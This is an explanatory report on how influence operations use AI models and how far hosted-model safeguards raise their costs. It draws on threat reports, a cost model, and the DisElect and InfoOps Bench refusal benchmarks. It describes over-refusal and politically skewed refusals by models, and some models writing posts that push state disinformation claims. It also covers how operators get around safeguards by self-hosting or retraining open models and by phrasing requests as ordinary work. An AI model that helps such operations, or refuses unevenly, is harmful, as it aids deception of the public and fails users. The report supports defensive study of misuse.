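# Which safeguards on consumer AI models slow down influence operations

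## How influence operations use AI models

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion that hides its origin, its sponsor or the coordination itself. Governments, political parties and exile movements run such operations, as do advertising firms on behalf of clients. The practice is older than generative AI. In 2019 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts, was showing memes to Americans who supported Black Lives Matter and to others who supported gun rights. These operations need writers, translators and people to manage the accounts, and AI models now do much of this work.

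Concealment separates an influence operation from ordinary campaigning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of the company's Claude models, uses a slightly looser definition, in which operators "typically" conceal themselves. Its cases include staff who wrote copy for Sputnik and RT, which the Russian state openly owns.

The person or organisation running an influence operation, called the operator, can access an AI model in two ways. A hosted model, such as Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, runs under its developer's control, and people use it through the company's app or through a programming interface that lets software send requests directly. Every request passes through the company's systems, so the company can monitor and limit use, and ban accounts. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, alter and run without the developer's supervision.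 Operators who run one on hardware they own or rent are self-hosting, and the developer has no account to close. The Russian fake-news network CopyCop has self-hosted models.

Some operators use both hosted and locally run models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose documents referred to hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones. A safeguard on a hosted model might make such an operator spend more money and time, use more staff and take more risk. Or the operator might just move the work to another model, which is called displacement.

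### Where AI enters an operation

Some influence operations use AI models for planning, before anything appears online. Three accounts that Anthropic tied to Iranian state propaganda bodies used Claude largely to prepare campaign plans, doctrine manuals, target databases and schedules for distributing posts. Another account, which Anthropic linked to the Istanbul technology company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, used Claude to build a system for profiling voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies from census data and millions of voter records.

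An operation then needs personas, the invented people it poses as. Models can write their biographies and generate their profile pictures. One operation, which Anthropic linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK, copied a real person instead. Its users had Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, imitate their style, and hold live conversations with the activist's contacts.

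The most obvious use is writing content, which lets very small teams produce a lot of it. A lone operator in the Gaibandha district of Bangladesh used a program to request 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image prompts from Claude at a time, and generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. In Kenya, another lone operator requested tweets in batches of 50 and told Claude to make them look spontaneous. That operator had already decided on the political message and used Claude to produce more tweets and make them sound natural.

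Translation often happens in the same step. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network. Their users translated and wrote posts for Rybar's own channels and apparently also for X and Telegram accounts with no visible tie to it. The Iranian users worked in six languages and planned to expand to 20.

At the posting stage, software matters more than text. The Malaysian platform managed over 1,000 fake X accounts and "warmed up" each one by making it behave like an ordinary user before using it in the operation. The Bangladeshi operator had a script that scheduled YouTube videos a month ahead.

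Amplification means making a post look popular. The Rybar-linked users had ChatGPT write batches of short comments. Accounts that appeared to be from different parts of the world then posted them. The Malaysian platform had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account.

AI seems to help influence operations least with reaching real readers. OpenAI saw some AI-written posts collect tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and it attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. In Anthropic's cases, content reached the most real people through state media, including radio and television. A safeguard on an AI model therefore affects how content is produced, but the audience depends mostly on channels the AI company does not control.

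Finally, operators use AI models to prepare paperwork for superiors and staff. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic, who produced material for a radio station, had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and a scoring system that fed into decisions on whom to fire. The Chinese user edited status reports in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but later reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

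### The LKM network

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency based in France. Anthropic tracks the case as GTG-54002.

The operators first set up the websites, registering the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and putting all the sites on shared infrastructure, though each posed as an independent local newsroom. Every outlet had a matching X account. More than 250 other X accounts, most created in June and July 2025 and many with AI-generated faces, were there to comment and share.

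Claude then wrote articles for the sites. Each request specified an exact length and three or four links to other pages on the site, which were meant to raise the site's search ranking. It also specified web formatting and output in JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read. Because the format was fixed, software could generate and publish the articles automatically.

Some of the articles were new, and others were real journalists' reporting that Claude rewrote with a political slant. The operators had one story rewritten with opposite ideological slants for different audiences, added politics to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated countries without their original context. The articles ran under the names of invented journalists. There were at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site.

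The main targets were the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), and the network had no consistent politics. Anthropic concludes that the agency was selling influence to whoever paid. It could not establish who the customers were, though it suspects someone with a stake in the conflict between the DRC and Rwanda. The 318 articles it counted about the DRC are weak evidence for that, since they make up less than 4% of the output. Stronger evidence is that the X accounts' fake followers in the first weeks were overwhelmingly tied to the DRC, and that on 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles on the conflict within three minutes of one another. Anthropic found no evidence that a government directed the work.

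Few people seem to have read the content that Anthropic identified, most of which drew little observable engagement. Tolerance.ca's *Anthropic a révélé une opération d'IA dont les journalistes de la RDC* (2026), a notice of an article by Jean Sovon for Global Voices, reports that journalists in the DRC had never even heard of the operation.

Anthropic's claim that it stopped the network early, before it could build an audience, is generous. The sites were publishing in coordination by 11 September 2025, and the company's report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards, so the network had at least eleven weeks and thousands of articles with which to attract readers. It may have failed to attract them on its own. The ban cut off one source of text, but the websites and X accounts ran on other companies' services, and Anthropic does not report whether LKM moved to another model.

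### Measuring reach: the Breakout Scale

Anthropic rated the LKM network Category Two on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, a longtime investigator of influence operations, proposed the scale in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* (2020) and explained it further in an essay in a guide for investigators by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022). The scale is based on how many platforms an operation's content is on and how many communities it reaches, both of which outsiders can observe while the operation is still running. Platforms include newspapers, broadcasters and the statements of celebrities as well as social media. A community is a group of like-minded people with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper.

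| Category | What it takes | Earlier example | Anthropic's 2026 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that only repost each other | Kenyan tweets |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on over 300 platforms and forums to little response | LKM; Malaysian platform; MEK-linked operation |
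| Three | Several communities on several social media platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream press covered it | Iranian state bodies; Bangladeshi fake news; a campaign by the United Arab Emirates against the Muslim Brotherhood |
| Four | Mainstream media carry the content beyond social media | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two Internet Research Agency tweets | Central African radio operation |
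| Five | Celebrities or political candidates amplify it | British opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn presenting leaks that Secondary Infektion had planted | None |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action follows, or the operation calls for violence | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that the Indian Chronicles operation had staged | None |

Anthropic's ninth case, the Russian state-media staff, has no rating.

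The scale measures potential impact, because content must be seen to persuade anyone but may reach many people without persuading them. A rating also describes a moment better than a whole campaign, since an operation rated low today may be rated higher next month. The pro-Chinese operation Spamouflage spent most of its time in Category Two, with cartoon-cat accounts sharing each other's videos, until Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one video to 1.7 million followers and moved the operation to Category Five.

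Companies do not always apply the categories strictly. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but it also reported no evidence of a wider audience beyond those accounts. Under the Brookings definitions, an operation that appears on several platforms but does not reach several communities belongs in Category Two. A one-category difference between ratings therefore deserves little weight.

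*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but works less well for those that don't seek a large audience. The MEK-linked operation is a plausible example of the latter. Its private conversations with an activist's contacts could have achieved what the operators wanted without raising it above Category Two.

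### The safeguards an operator meets

Someone who sets out to run an operation on a hosted model runs into the company's safeguards in roughly this order:

1. At sign-up, account verification ties the account to something like a phone number, a payment card or an identity document.
2. Opening the account also binds the operator to a usage policy, the developer's written rules on what people may do with its models.
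3. Once the operator starts typing, refusal training can make the model decline requests that its developer considers harmful.
4. A rate limit caps how much one account can use the model in a given time.
5. The output may carry a watermark, which is a hidden signal that a detector can find, or provenance metadata, a signed record of how a file came about.
6. Behind the scenes, the company searches for signs of coordinated abuse and bans the accounts it connects to an operation.
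7. After a ban, the company may publish a threat report, its account of the misuse it found and stopped, and pass identifying details to other companies.

In the LKM case, Anthropic describes a ban, new detection methods and a published list of sample sites. It mentions no refusals, and a request to rewrite a news article to a set length looks much like ordinary publishing work.

### What the companies can and cannot see

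Most of the evidence on how these safeguards perform comes from the companies that built them, and those companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so nobody can tell from them how common influence operations are on Claude or what share of attempts the safeguards stop.

The companies also know only about the operations they catch, and careless operators are easier to catch. The Iranian users used foreign phone numbers and VPNs to hide their location, but repeatedly named their own institutions in conversations with Claude. Two of Anthropic's nine cases started with outside tips, one from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner and one from OpenAI. More discreet operators may go undetected, and the companies learn of work on self-hosted models only when someone mentions it to a hosted model, as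 the Chinese user did.

An AI company cannot directly see what happens to content after it leaves the service. Anthropic's investigators had to search the open internet for text that matched Claude's output. For the Russian state-media accounts, they found, among other things, a Telegram post with about 2,000 views and copy that had aired, but they could not tell what share of the outlets' output had involved Claude. Operators' own figures are unreliable. The Malaysian platform's dashboard recorded millions in engagement for one senior official, but Anthropic could not verify that number, and a firm selling the service had an incentive to inflate it.

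AI companies also have an interest in looking vigilant, and reporting that they banned a large network with very few readers makes them look good. The low readership may well be real, since The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that other platforms report the same thing. But this doesn't show that the ban caused it.

Outsiders can check some of this. Anthropic published domains and account names, and All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who was behind the Central African operation. But Anthropic keeps the prompts and account records. Malaysia's government had to ask the company for information about the operation aimed at Malaysian voters, according to Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026), an AFP story on a Danish fact-checking site.

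## What an operation pays for, and how a safeguard could raise the bill

How much a ban or a refusal hurts an influence operation depends on what the operation spends its money on. Before generative AI, much of that money went on people. During the 2016 US election campaign, a team of 400 at the Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025, *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*). Such "troll farms" needed infrastructure and supervision as well as salaries, as *Puppets or partners?* (2026) notes.

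AI has made the writing much cheaper, but the other costs remain. An operator now pays for:

- generation, the price of getting drafts out of a model
- human review, the staff time that goes into prompting the model, reading the drafts and throwing out the bad ones
- accounts, both on the AI service and on the social media platforms where the posts will appear
- distribution, meaning whatever puts a post in front of readers, such as websites, adverts and accounts with a following
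- losses when caught, such as the time it takes to replace a banned account

Suppose an operator wants n usable posts. The expected bill is

C = (n / p) × (g + r + qK) + A + D

Here p is the share of drafts good enough to use, so an operator who needs n usable drafts must generate n / p. Each draft costs g to generate and r to review, and carries a chance q of getting the operator caught, with a loss of K each time. A is the cost of accounts and D is the cost of distribution. Unusable drafts count in full because they also take up staff time and give the company another chance to notice the operation.

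Everything before A and D is a simplified version of the model in Musser (2023), *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. Musser left out accounts and distribution, but noted that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing its posts.

| Safeguard | Term it acts on | How it could raise the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | p | More drafts fail, so each usable post takes more staff time |
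| Usage policy | None directly | It gives the company grounds to refuse or ban |
| Rate limit | A | The same output needs more accounts |
| Account verification | A and K | Each account costs more to open and to replace |
| Watermark or provenance metadata | D | Platforms that check for the signal can label or remove posts |
| Detection and bans | q and K | The company catches the operator more often, and the operator has to start again |
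| Threat report | K and D | Other companies can remove the operation's websites and accounts |

Watermarks fit the formula least well because, as Musser points out, they make the output less valuable to a propagandist without making it more expensive to generate. None of the seven safeguards raises g, the price of a draft, and AI companies have a commercial incentive to keep cutting that price.

### The switching ceiling

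An operator who finds a hosted model too expensive can go elsewhere. Say a campaign would cost $10,000 on a hosted model with no safeguards, and $12,000 by the next-cheapest method. If the safeguards add $1,500, the operator stays and pays $11,500. If they would add $50,000, the operator leaves and pays $12,000. The safeguards can't cost this operator more than $2,000, however good they are. In general:

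extra cost from safeguards ≤ cost of the next-cheapest option − cost of the hosted model without safeguards

The switching ceiling is the cost of an operation's next-cheapest option, since the operation can switch if a safeguard raises its costs above that. The alternative could be a rival company's hosted model, an open-weight model or a team of human writers, and its cost includes setup.

When the alternative is an open-weight model, the ceiling follows from the formula. Accounts and distribution cost about the same either way, so they drop out. Nobody monitors a self-hosted model, so q is zero. Call the usable share p₁ for the hosted model and p₂ for the open one, let F be the cost of setting up the open one, and assume that drafts from both cost the same to generate and review. The cost of each usable post is then:

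- hosted model: (g + r + qK) / p₁
- open-weight model: (g + r) / p₂ + F / n

The operator stays with the hosted model only while it is cheaper. Monitoring accounts for qK / p₁ of the hosted cost, so the most it can add to each usable post is

(g + r) × (1 / p₂ − 1 / p₁) + F / n

The first part shrinks as open models catch up with hosted ones and disappears once they are equally good. The second part shrinks per post as the campaign grows. In Musser's 2023 example, an operator spends $600 to fine-tune an open model, or 60 cents a post over 1,000 posts and 0.06 cents a post over a million. Monitoring can therefore cost a small operator more per post than a large one.

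Open models may already be good enough for some of this work. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) tested small models that run locally and found that their personas kept a very consistent voice across contexts, though this consistency might also help investigators spot them. A company's refusal rules, terms of service and usage logs don't carry over to a local copy of an open model, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*. Fairly light retraining can also weaken or remove the refusals built into the model itself.

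The ceiling assumes an operator who knows the alternatives and picks the cheapest, but Musser doubted that propagandists are so rational. Deepfakes remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed. In 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's stock refusal messages. Their operators were apparently using a guarded model, and carelessly, when open models were cheaper by Musser's figures even for fairly small campaigns. Safeguards can cost operators like these more than the ceiling.

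The ceiling also applies only to costs an operator can foresee. An operator who expected to go unnoticed might lose a whole network of websites after a threat report, which could cost far more than switching early would have.

### Musser's estimates from 2023

Musser asked whether language models would save propagandists money on short social media posts, and whether monitoring could cancel the saving. Musser took the figures for human labour from press reports about the Internet Research Agency and Cyber Front Z, a similar Russian outfit. The reports implied wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. Across 10,000 random combinations of values from these and other ranges, a human-written post cost 44 cents on average.

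With a model, staff review drafts instead of writing posts. Musser assumed that they could review two to ten times as fast as they could write, a range based on studies of programmers using AI to complete code. Generation costs little compared with wages, so if reviewing is four times as fast as writing, a model pays for itself once about one draft in four is usable. Musser's average break-even threshold was 25%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%.

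Above that threshold, the savings grow quickly, reaching about 70% of the cost of content for a highly reliable model. A model that produces usable drafts 75% of the time would save around $3 million over 10 million posts, with an interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Musser estimates that operations tied to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each posted more than 10 million tweets by the end of 2021.

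Musser then added monitoring, with each detection taking up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, worth about $7 on average. If human writers were the only alternative, a company would have to catch the operator once every 25 drafts to make a model with 75% usable drafts not worth using. If an open model 90% as good as the hosted one were available, the operator would switch to it at roughly one detection per 500 drafts. Monitoring would then add less than $250,000 to the operator's costs over 10 million posts, and better detection would add nothing more.

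The paper is inconsistent on this last result. Its sensitivity analysis gives a maximum cost of $740,000 when 75% of the hosted model's drafts and 70% of the open model's are usable, with an interval reaching $3.0 million. But Musser's formula gives an average of about $100,000 for those two rates, and at most about $930,000 for any values in the stated ranges. The figure of under $250,000 fits the formula, so it is safer to use.

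The labour figures are also uncertain. If 400 people produce 1,000 items a week, each produces two or three a week, whereas Musser's sources suggest several posts an hour. The two counts probably cover different kinds of work, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about these organisations' productivity. The direction of Musser's result doesn't depend on these figures, because a good alternative to the safeguarded model limits how much a safeguard can add to an operation's costs, whatever the wage.

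### The price of 9,000 articles in 2026

LKM's fake news sites published about 9,000 articles. A campaign of that size makes a useful test of Musser's method at current prices, with some assumptions:

- Each draft uses 2,000 tokens of input, for the instructions and a source article, and 1,000 tokens of output. A token is a word or part of one, so the article would run to about 750 words.
- Three drafts in four are usable, so the operator needs 12,000.
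- A person takes an hour to write an article and ten minutes to review one, at $5.47 an hour, the midpoint of Musser's wage range.

The Claude price below comes from Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the OpenAI prices come from a vendor's guide, Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026).

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of 12,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $8 |
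| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $168 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $672 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $840 |

Reviewing those drafts would take 2,000 hours and cost about $10,900. Having people write all 9,000 articles would take 9,000 hours and cost about $49,200. AI therefore cuts the cost by about three-quarters, and even with the most expensive model, generating the text accounts for only 7% of the remaining cost. Providers also charge for the reasoning some models do before answering, which could multiply the cost of generation, but the cheap models would still cost very little compared with the reviewers.

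Prices for the most expensive models have hardly changed since 2023, but prices for the cheapest have fallen sharply. Musser put GPT-4 at $60 per million tokens in 2023, and Luna's output now costs less than a hundredth of that.

If an open model were 90% as good as the hosted one, the operator of this campaign would need about 1,330 more drafts, which would take 222 hours and about $1,200 to review. Together, the safeguards on the hosted model could therefore add at most about $1,200, plus the cost of setting up the open model, before the operator would save money by switching. A French agency would have to pay higher wages than the Russian ones Musser used, which would raise the $1,200 in proportion. But an operator who published automatically, as LKM's fixed format allowed, could skip most of the review and pay for little besides generation.

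Cheap text also affects who can run an operation. C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea, told Axios in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI was lowering the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence operations.

### A Russian-backed site before and after AI

Musser's savings are estimates, but *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened when a real operation started using AI. DC Weekly was a fake American news site with invented journalists, part of a Russian operation that the BBC and Clemson University exposed in December 2023. The researchers had already downloaded a nearly complete record of its posts, and they analysed the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023.

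Until 20 September 2023 the site copied its articles almost word for word, mostly from RT and the American site The Gateway Pundit, and often replaced the original outlet's name with its own. After that date it used a model to rewrite stories, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators carelessly published some of the model's notes along with the articles. One note named OpenAI's GPT-3 as the author, and others repeated instructions to sound cynical about NATO or to favour Republicans.

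Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after the site switched to AI. This estimate is conservative, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch and the researchers used the busier months before that as their baseline. They couldn't rule out that something else in the operation changed at the same time.

The articles also mixed more topics, and their average entropy, a measure of that mix, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Variety within each article isn't quite the same as variety across the site. The change of sources is more direct evidence of the site's variety, since the operators could now take mainstream or Russian-language stories and have the model add the slant they wanted.

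To test persuasiveness, Wack and colleagues randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and surveyed 880 American adults. After reading, people rated how far they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the site. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the baseline. The older ones raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and people found the site equally credible in both periods. This was a respectable result for GPT-3, since the older articles used text that people at RT and The Gateway Pundit had published for their own readers, but twenty articles on one subject are a small sample.

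The study is weaker evidence that AI saves money, because Wack and colleagues had no figures for the site's spending, and the site's old method of copying other people's articles must have cost very little. GPT-3 gave the operators more articles, a slant of their choosing and text that no longer matched its source in a web search. This fits with *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, 2025), which found that AI was useful for working across languages and formats and for evading detection by people and algorithms.

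DC Weekly could therefore have gone back to copying, which needed no model, if OpenAI had cut it off. It might have published less than half as much, but its costs would barely have changed.

Most of DC Weekly's articles were probably there to make the site look real. The operation used the site to spread more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story on social media.

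### Distribution often matters more than text

Operation "Fish Food" is OpenAI's name for the Rybar-linked accounts that wrote comments in batches. In one case, a single prompt produced seven tweets, and investigators found six on six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views, on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57, on an account with 827. All seven took the same effort to write, so the gap supports OpenAI's view that the posting account matters most.

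This is only one batch, and the tweets were not identical, so wording may have affected the view counts. The larger account also got more views per follower, roughly one for every four followers, compared with one for every fifteen for the smaller account. But no plausible difference in wording would raise a tweet from 57 views to 150,000 without an existing audience.

The same user's plans suggest how much an operator might spend on everything besides text. A list of services for clients included paid articles in French-language media, a website for "investigative journalism" about Africa and a network of accounts to amplify posts. Another proposal, apparently for interfering in an African election, called for local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. These were sales pitches, and OpenAI found no sign of the work on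 the ground. Even so, 12,000 article drafts from the most expensive model in the table above would cost less than 0.2% of $600,000.

Russian state media don't need to buy an audience in this way. Anthropic banned four accounts (tracked together as GTG-24015) whose users had Claude prepare material for outlets including Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. One user was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who turned Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Other outlets repeated the stories, making them look independently confirmed. The former editor also spread invented claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election.

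A contractor in the same group wrote Spanish articles for Sputnik and for a supposedly independent Telegram channel. An employee of a state-owned outlet used Claude for headlines, on-screen captions and voiceover scripts, drawing on Russian newswires, the defence ministry and the foreign intelligence service. In both cases, Claude did a sub-editor's work in a newsroom that already had editors and an audience.

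The Russian state had already paid for D in the formula. Banning the four accounts took away a tool that, according to Anthropic, let one employee produce far more than they could alone. The outlets may have needed more staff time as a result, but they kept their channels and editors. The wide reach that Anthropic found for state media is a better measure of the size of those channels than of the success of the AI text.

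*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a social network in which a post has no effect until a simulated user comes across it, and even then it may not change that user's views. This is an assumption, based on earlier research that found trust in the source, repetition and prior beliefs all matter alongside the number of messages. A safeguard can therefore reduce an operation's output but leave its audience almost unchanged, if the posts that disappear are the ones nobody was reading.

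### Five tests for a safeguard

A safeguard can affect an operation in five ways, and each needs different evidence.

1. Did the operator stop? This would be the clearest success, but an AI company can only see that an operator has left its own service. The people behind DC Weekly lost their cover in December 2023, and similar fake local news sites appeared within months.
2. Did the operator produce less? Answering this takes a count of posts or articles before and after, wherever they appeared. Wack and colleagues could make one because they had the site's full record.
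3. Did the operator pay more? The relevant figure is the cost of each usable post. Operators rarely reveal their spending, so the evidence is usually indirect, such as extra accounts or hours spent rewording requests.
4. Did the operation reach fewer people? This depends on real readers, and neither the number of banned accounts nor the number of missing posts can stand in for them.
5. Did the operator move? The new model may be worse or more expensive, in which case the safeguard still achieved something, up to the switching ceiling. If it is just as good and just as cheap, the operator has lost only the time it took to switch.

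## Refusal training

Refusal training acts while the operator is prompting the model. In the cost formula, it lowers p, the share of usable drafts. It only works when the model detects that a request is harmful, and requests from influence operations often look like ordinary office work.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word on a huge body of text. At that stage the model will continue a fake news story as readily as a recipe. Refusals come from later training, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model requests paired with the replies they want, including refusals of harmful requests, and adjust it to produce similar replies. In reinforcement learning, the model answers many more requests, human raters or another model score the answers, and developers adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds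 of answer more likely. Testers then look for harmful requests the model still fulfills, and developers use what they find in later training.

Refusal training gives a model a tendency to refuse harmful requests, which can vary with the wording, language and topic of the request. If developers reward refusals too much, the model also refuses harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal.

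Training a model to either answer fully or refuse works badly when the same request could come from a student or a criminal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method that replaced this approach in OpenAI's GPT-5. The model still learns written safety rules, but its reward depends more on what the answer contains than on what the user seems to intend. Training penalizes unsafe answers in proportion to the harm they could do and rewards helpful ones, even if they only steer the user towards something safer. Compared with the earlier model o3, GPT-5 gave safer answers to ambiguous requests and was more helpful, and its remaining failures were less severe.

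Training models to leave out or soften harmful content probably works better for dangerous knowledge than for propaganda. An answer about explosives is much less dangerous without the quantities, but an influence operation may still be able to use a toned-down political post.

Companies can also use a filter, separate software that checks requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user, and blocks anything it classifies as harmful. A company can change a filter without retraining the model. But the filter stays on the company's systems, so people who download an open-weight model get its refusal training without the filter. Outsiders often can't tell a filter from a trained refusal, so most tests measure the two together.

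### Why propaganda is hard to refuse

A request for political tweets doesn't show whether a network of fake accounts will post them, which is what would make them part of an influence operation. Tweets praising an energy minister are therefore unlike instructions for making a nerve agent, which are dangerous whoever asks for them. Anthropic found that a Kenyan operator who asked Claude for such tweets, to be posted by a network of fake accounts, used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands.

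OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more elaborate example, in which operators in Russia used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an expert community based in Israel. The institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty" index that favored Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles linked to these experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. ChatGPT played no part in the expert list, the index or the articles. The operators used it to write posts recommending the articles, and replies asking real Substack users to follow the institute's channel. OpenAI does not mention any refusals by ChatGPT.

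These requests hinted at their purpose. The operators told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian, and the Kenyan operator wanted tweets that looked spontaneous. But plenty of honest people want help sounding like a native speaker, or less like a press release, and a model that refused all such requests would lose many legitimate users.

*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) is a set of test prompts for this problem. Each group of prompts keeps the task roughly the same but changes the user's purpose from benign to ambiguous to malicious, so testers can check whether the model's help changes too. Real operators seldom state a malicious purpose. OpenAI (2025) says its investigations look at patterns of behaviour rather than single exchanges, but the model has to refuse during the exchange, when there may be no pattern to see.

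### DisElect, an early test

Williams and colleagues systematically tested whether models refuse to help with influence operations. Their prompt set, DisElect, is based on an imaginary operation around a British election. Half of its 2,200 malicious prompts concern false information about voting in 50 towns, such as a changed polling date. The other half concern claims about 50 members of parliament, such as an arrest for drug possession. The prompts cover each piece the operation would need: a news article, a Twitter biography for a fake account, a post about the news and a reply agreeing with the post. None of the prompts uses a trick to get past refusals.

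The 13 models tested dated from 2019 to April 2024. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than 10% of the prompts on either topic; GPT-4 did not. Some of the older models produced text too incoherent to use, which limited them more than any safeguard did.

Refusal rates were low partly because of the prompts. Judging by the templates, about one in eleven asked only for the biography of a left-wing or right-wing resident of a British town, which no model should refuse. One of the four claims about MPs was that they had approved a nuclear power station. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that much of this content looks "anodyne at face value", but much of the content that real operations request does too.

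The three models that did refuse all turned down requests for a right-wing voice much more often than requests for a left-wing one, so a left-wing operator would have met fewer obstacles than a right-wing one running the same operation. They also refused more often when the target was a woman or a Labour MP than when it was a man or a Conservative. Llama 2 and Gemma even refused some of 50 harmless questions about the election.

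Refusals did hinder the use of Llama 2 and Gemma, though. When Williams and colleagues asked people to tell the models' text from human writing, refusals immediately gave both models away. Without them, both would have been among the most convincing models.

### How InfoOps Bench works

A newer test, *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), measured how often 17 models would write social media posts promoting claims taken from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. Its four authors work at pattrn.ai, which monitors influence operations. The firm benefits if the threat looks serious, but it also has access to material that other researchers would struggle to collect.

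The firm's system collects about a million articles and posts a week from state media, from covert sites that investigators have tied to a state, and from the accounts of officials and diplomats. Software extracts individual claims and removes duplicates. A language model then rates each claim from 1 to 10 by how much harm it would do if it were false and many citizens believed it. A false report that nationwide martial law was coming would score 10. Another model, GPT-5 mini, checks the claims against mainstream news and fact-checking sites. The benchmark keeps only high-harm claims that the checker did not find to be true. It samples 50 claims a week, so developers can't train a model on the answers in advance.

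Each model receives each claim in four different prompts. The plainest is a request for a social media post, and another is a request for a rewrite. The most manipulative ones give the model the role of a news influencer or an advocacy campaigner. None of the prompts mentions disinformation, where the claim came from or whether it is true.

A judge model, Mistral Small 3.1, then checks whether each response contains something that could be posted, whether the claim is still there, and whether the model made the claim more harmful, kept it as it was or toned it down. The main measure, the compliance rate, is the share of responses in which the claim is at least as harmful as the original. The judge agreed with human labels 92.3% of the time on this measure and 84.6% of the time on the exact severity label.

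### What the 17 models did

The scores below come from the July 2026 line-up, which includes neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor any GPT-6 model. The last column gives compliance on a separate set of harmless political claims. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Compliance | Toned down | Wrote a post | Harmless claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0 | 2.7 | 19.1 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 20.1 | 72 |
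| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2 | 20.0 | 55.8 | 70 |
| Kimi K3 | 25.3 | 13.7 | 52.8 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 35.4 | 100.0 | 95 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.1 | 30.1 | 99.8 | 96 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.6 | 24.7 | 99.6 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.7 | 2.1 | 67.4 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.8 | 11.7 | 82.7 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 65.7 | 5.4 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.5 | 15.6 | 85.0 | 91 |
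| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.6 | 4.6 | 75.7 | 96 |
| GLM 5.2 | 75.6 | 8.7 | 86.9 | 99 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.3 | 6.3 | 85.1 | 97 |
| Ministral 3B | 87.9 | 7.5 | 99.8 | 95 |
| Ministral 8B | 88.6 | 7.8 | 99.9 | 97 |
| Ministral 14B | 90.7 | 6.9 | 99.9 | 96 |

The company that made a model matters far more than the model's size. The three Ministral models, from the French company Mistral, range from 3 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but score within three points of each other. Newer models can also be less strict than older ones. Claude Opus 5 complied with 13.2% of requests, while its predecessor, Opus 4.8, complied with around 3%.

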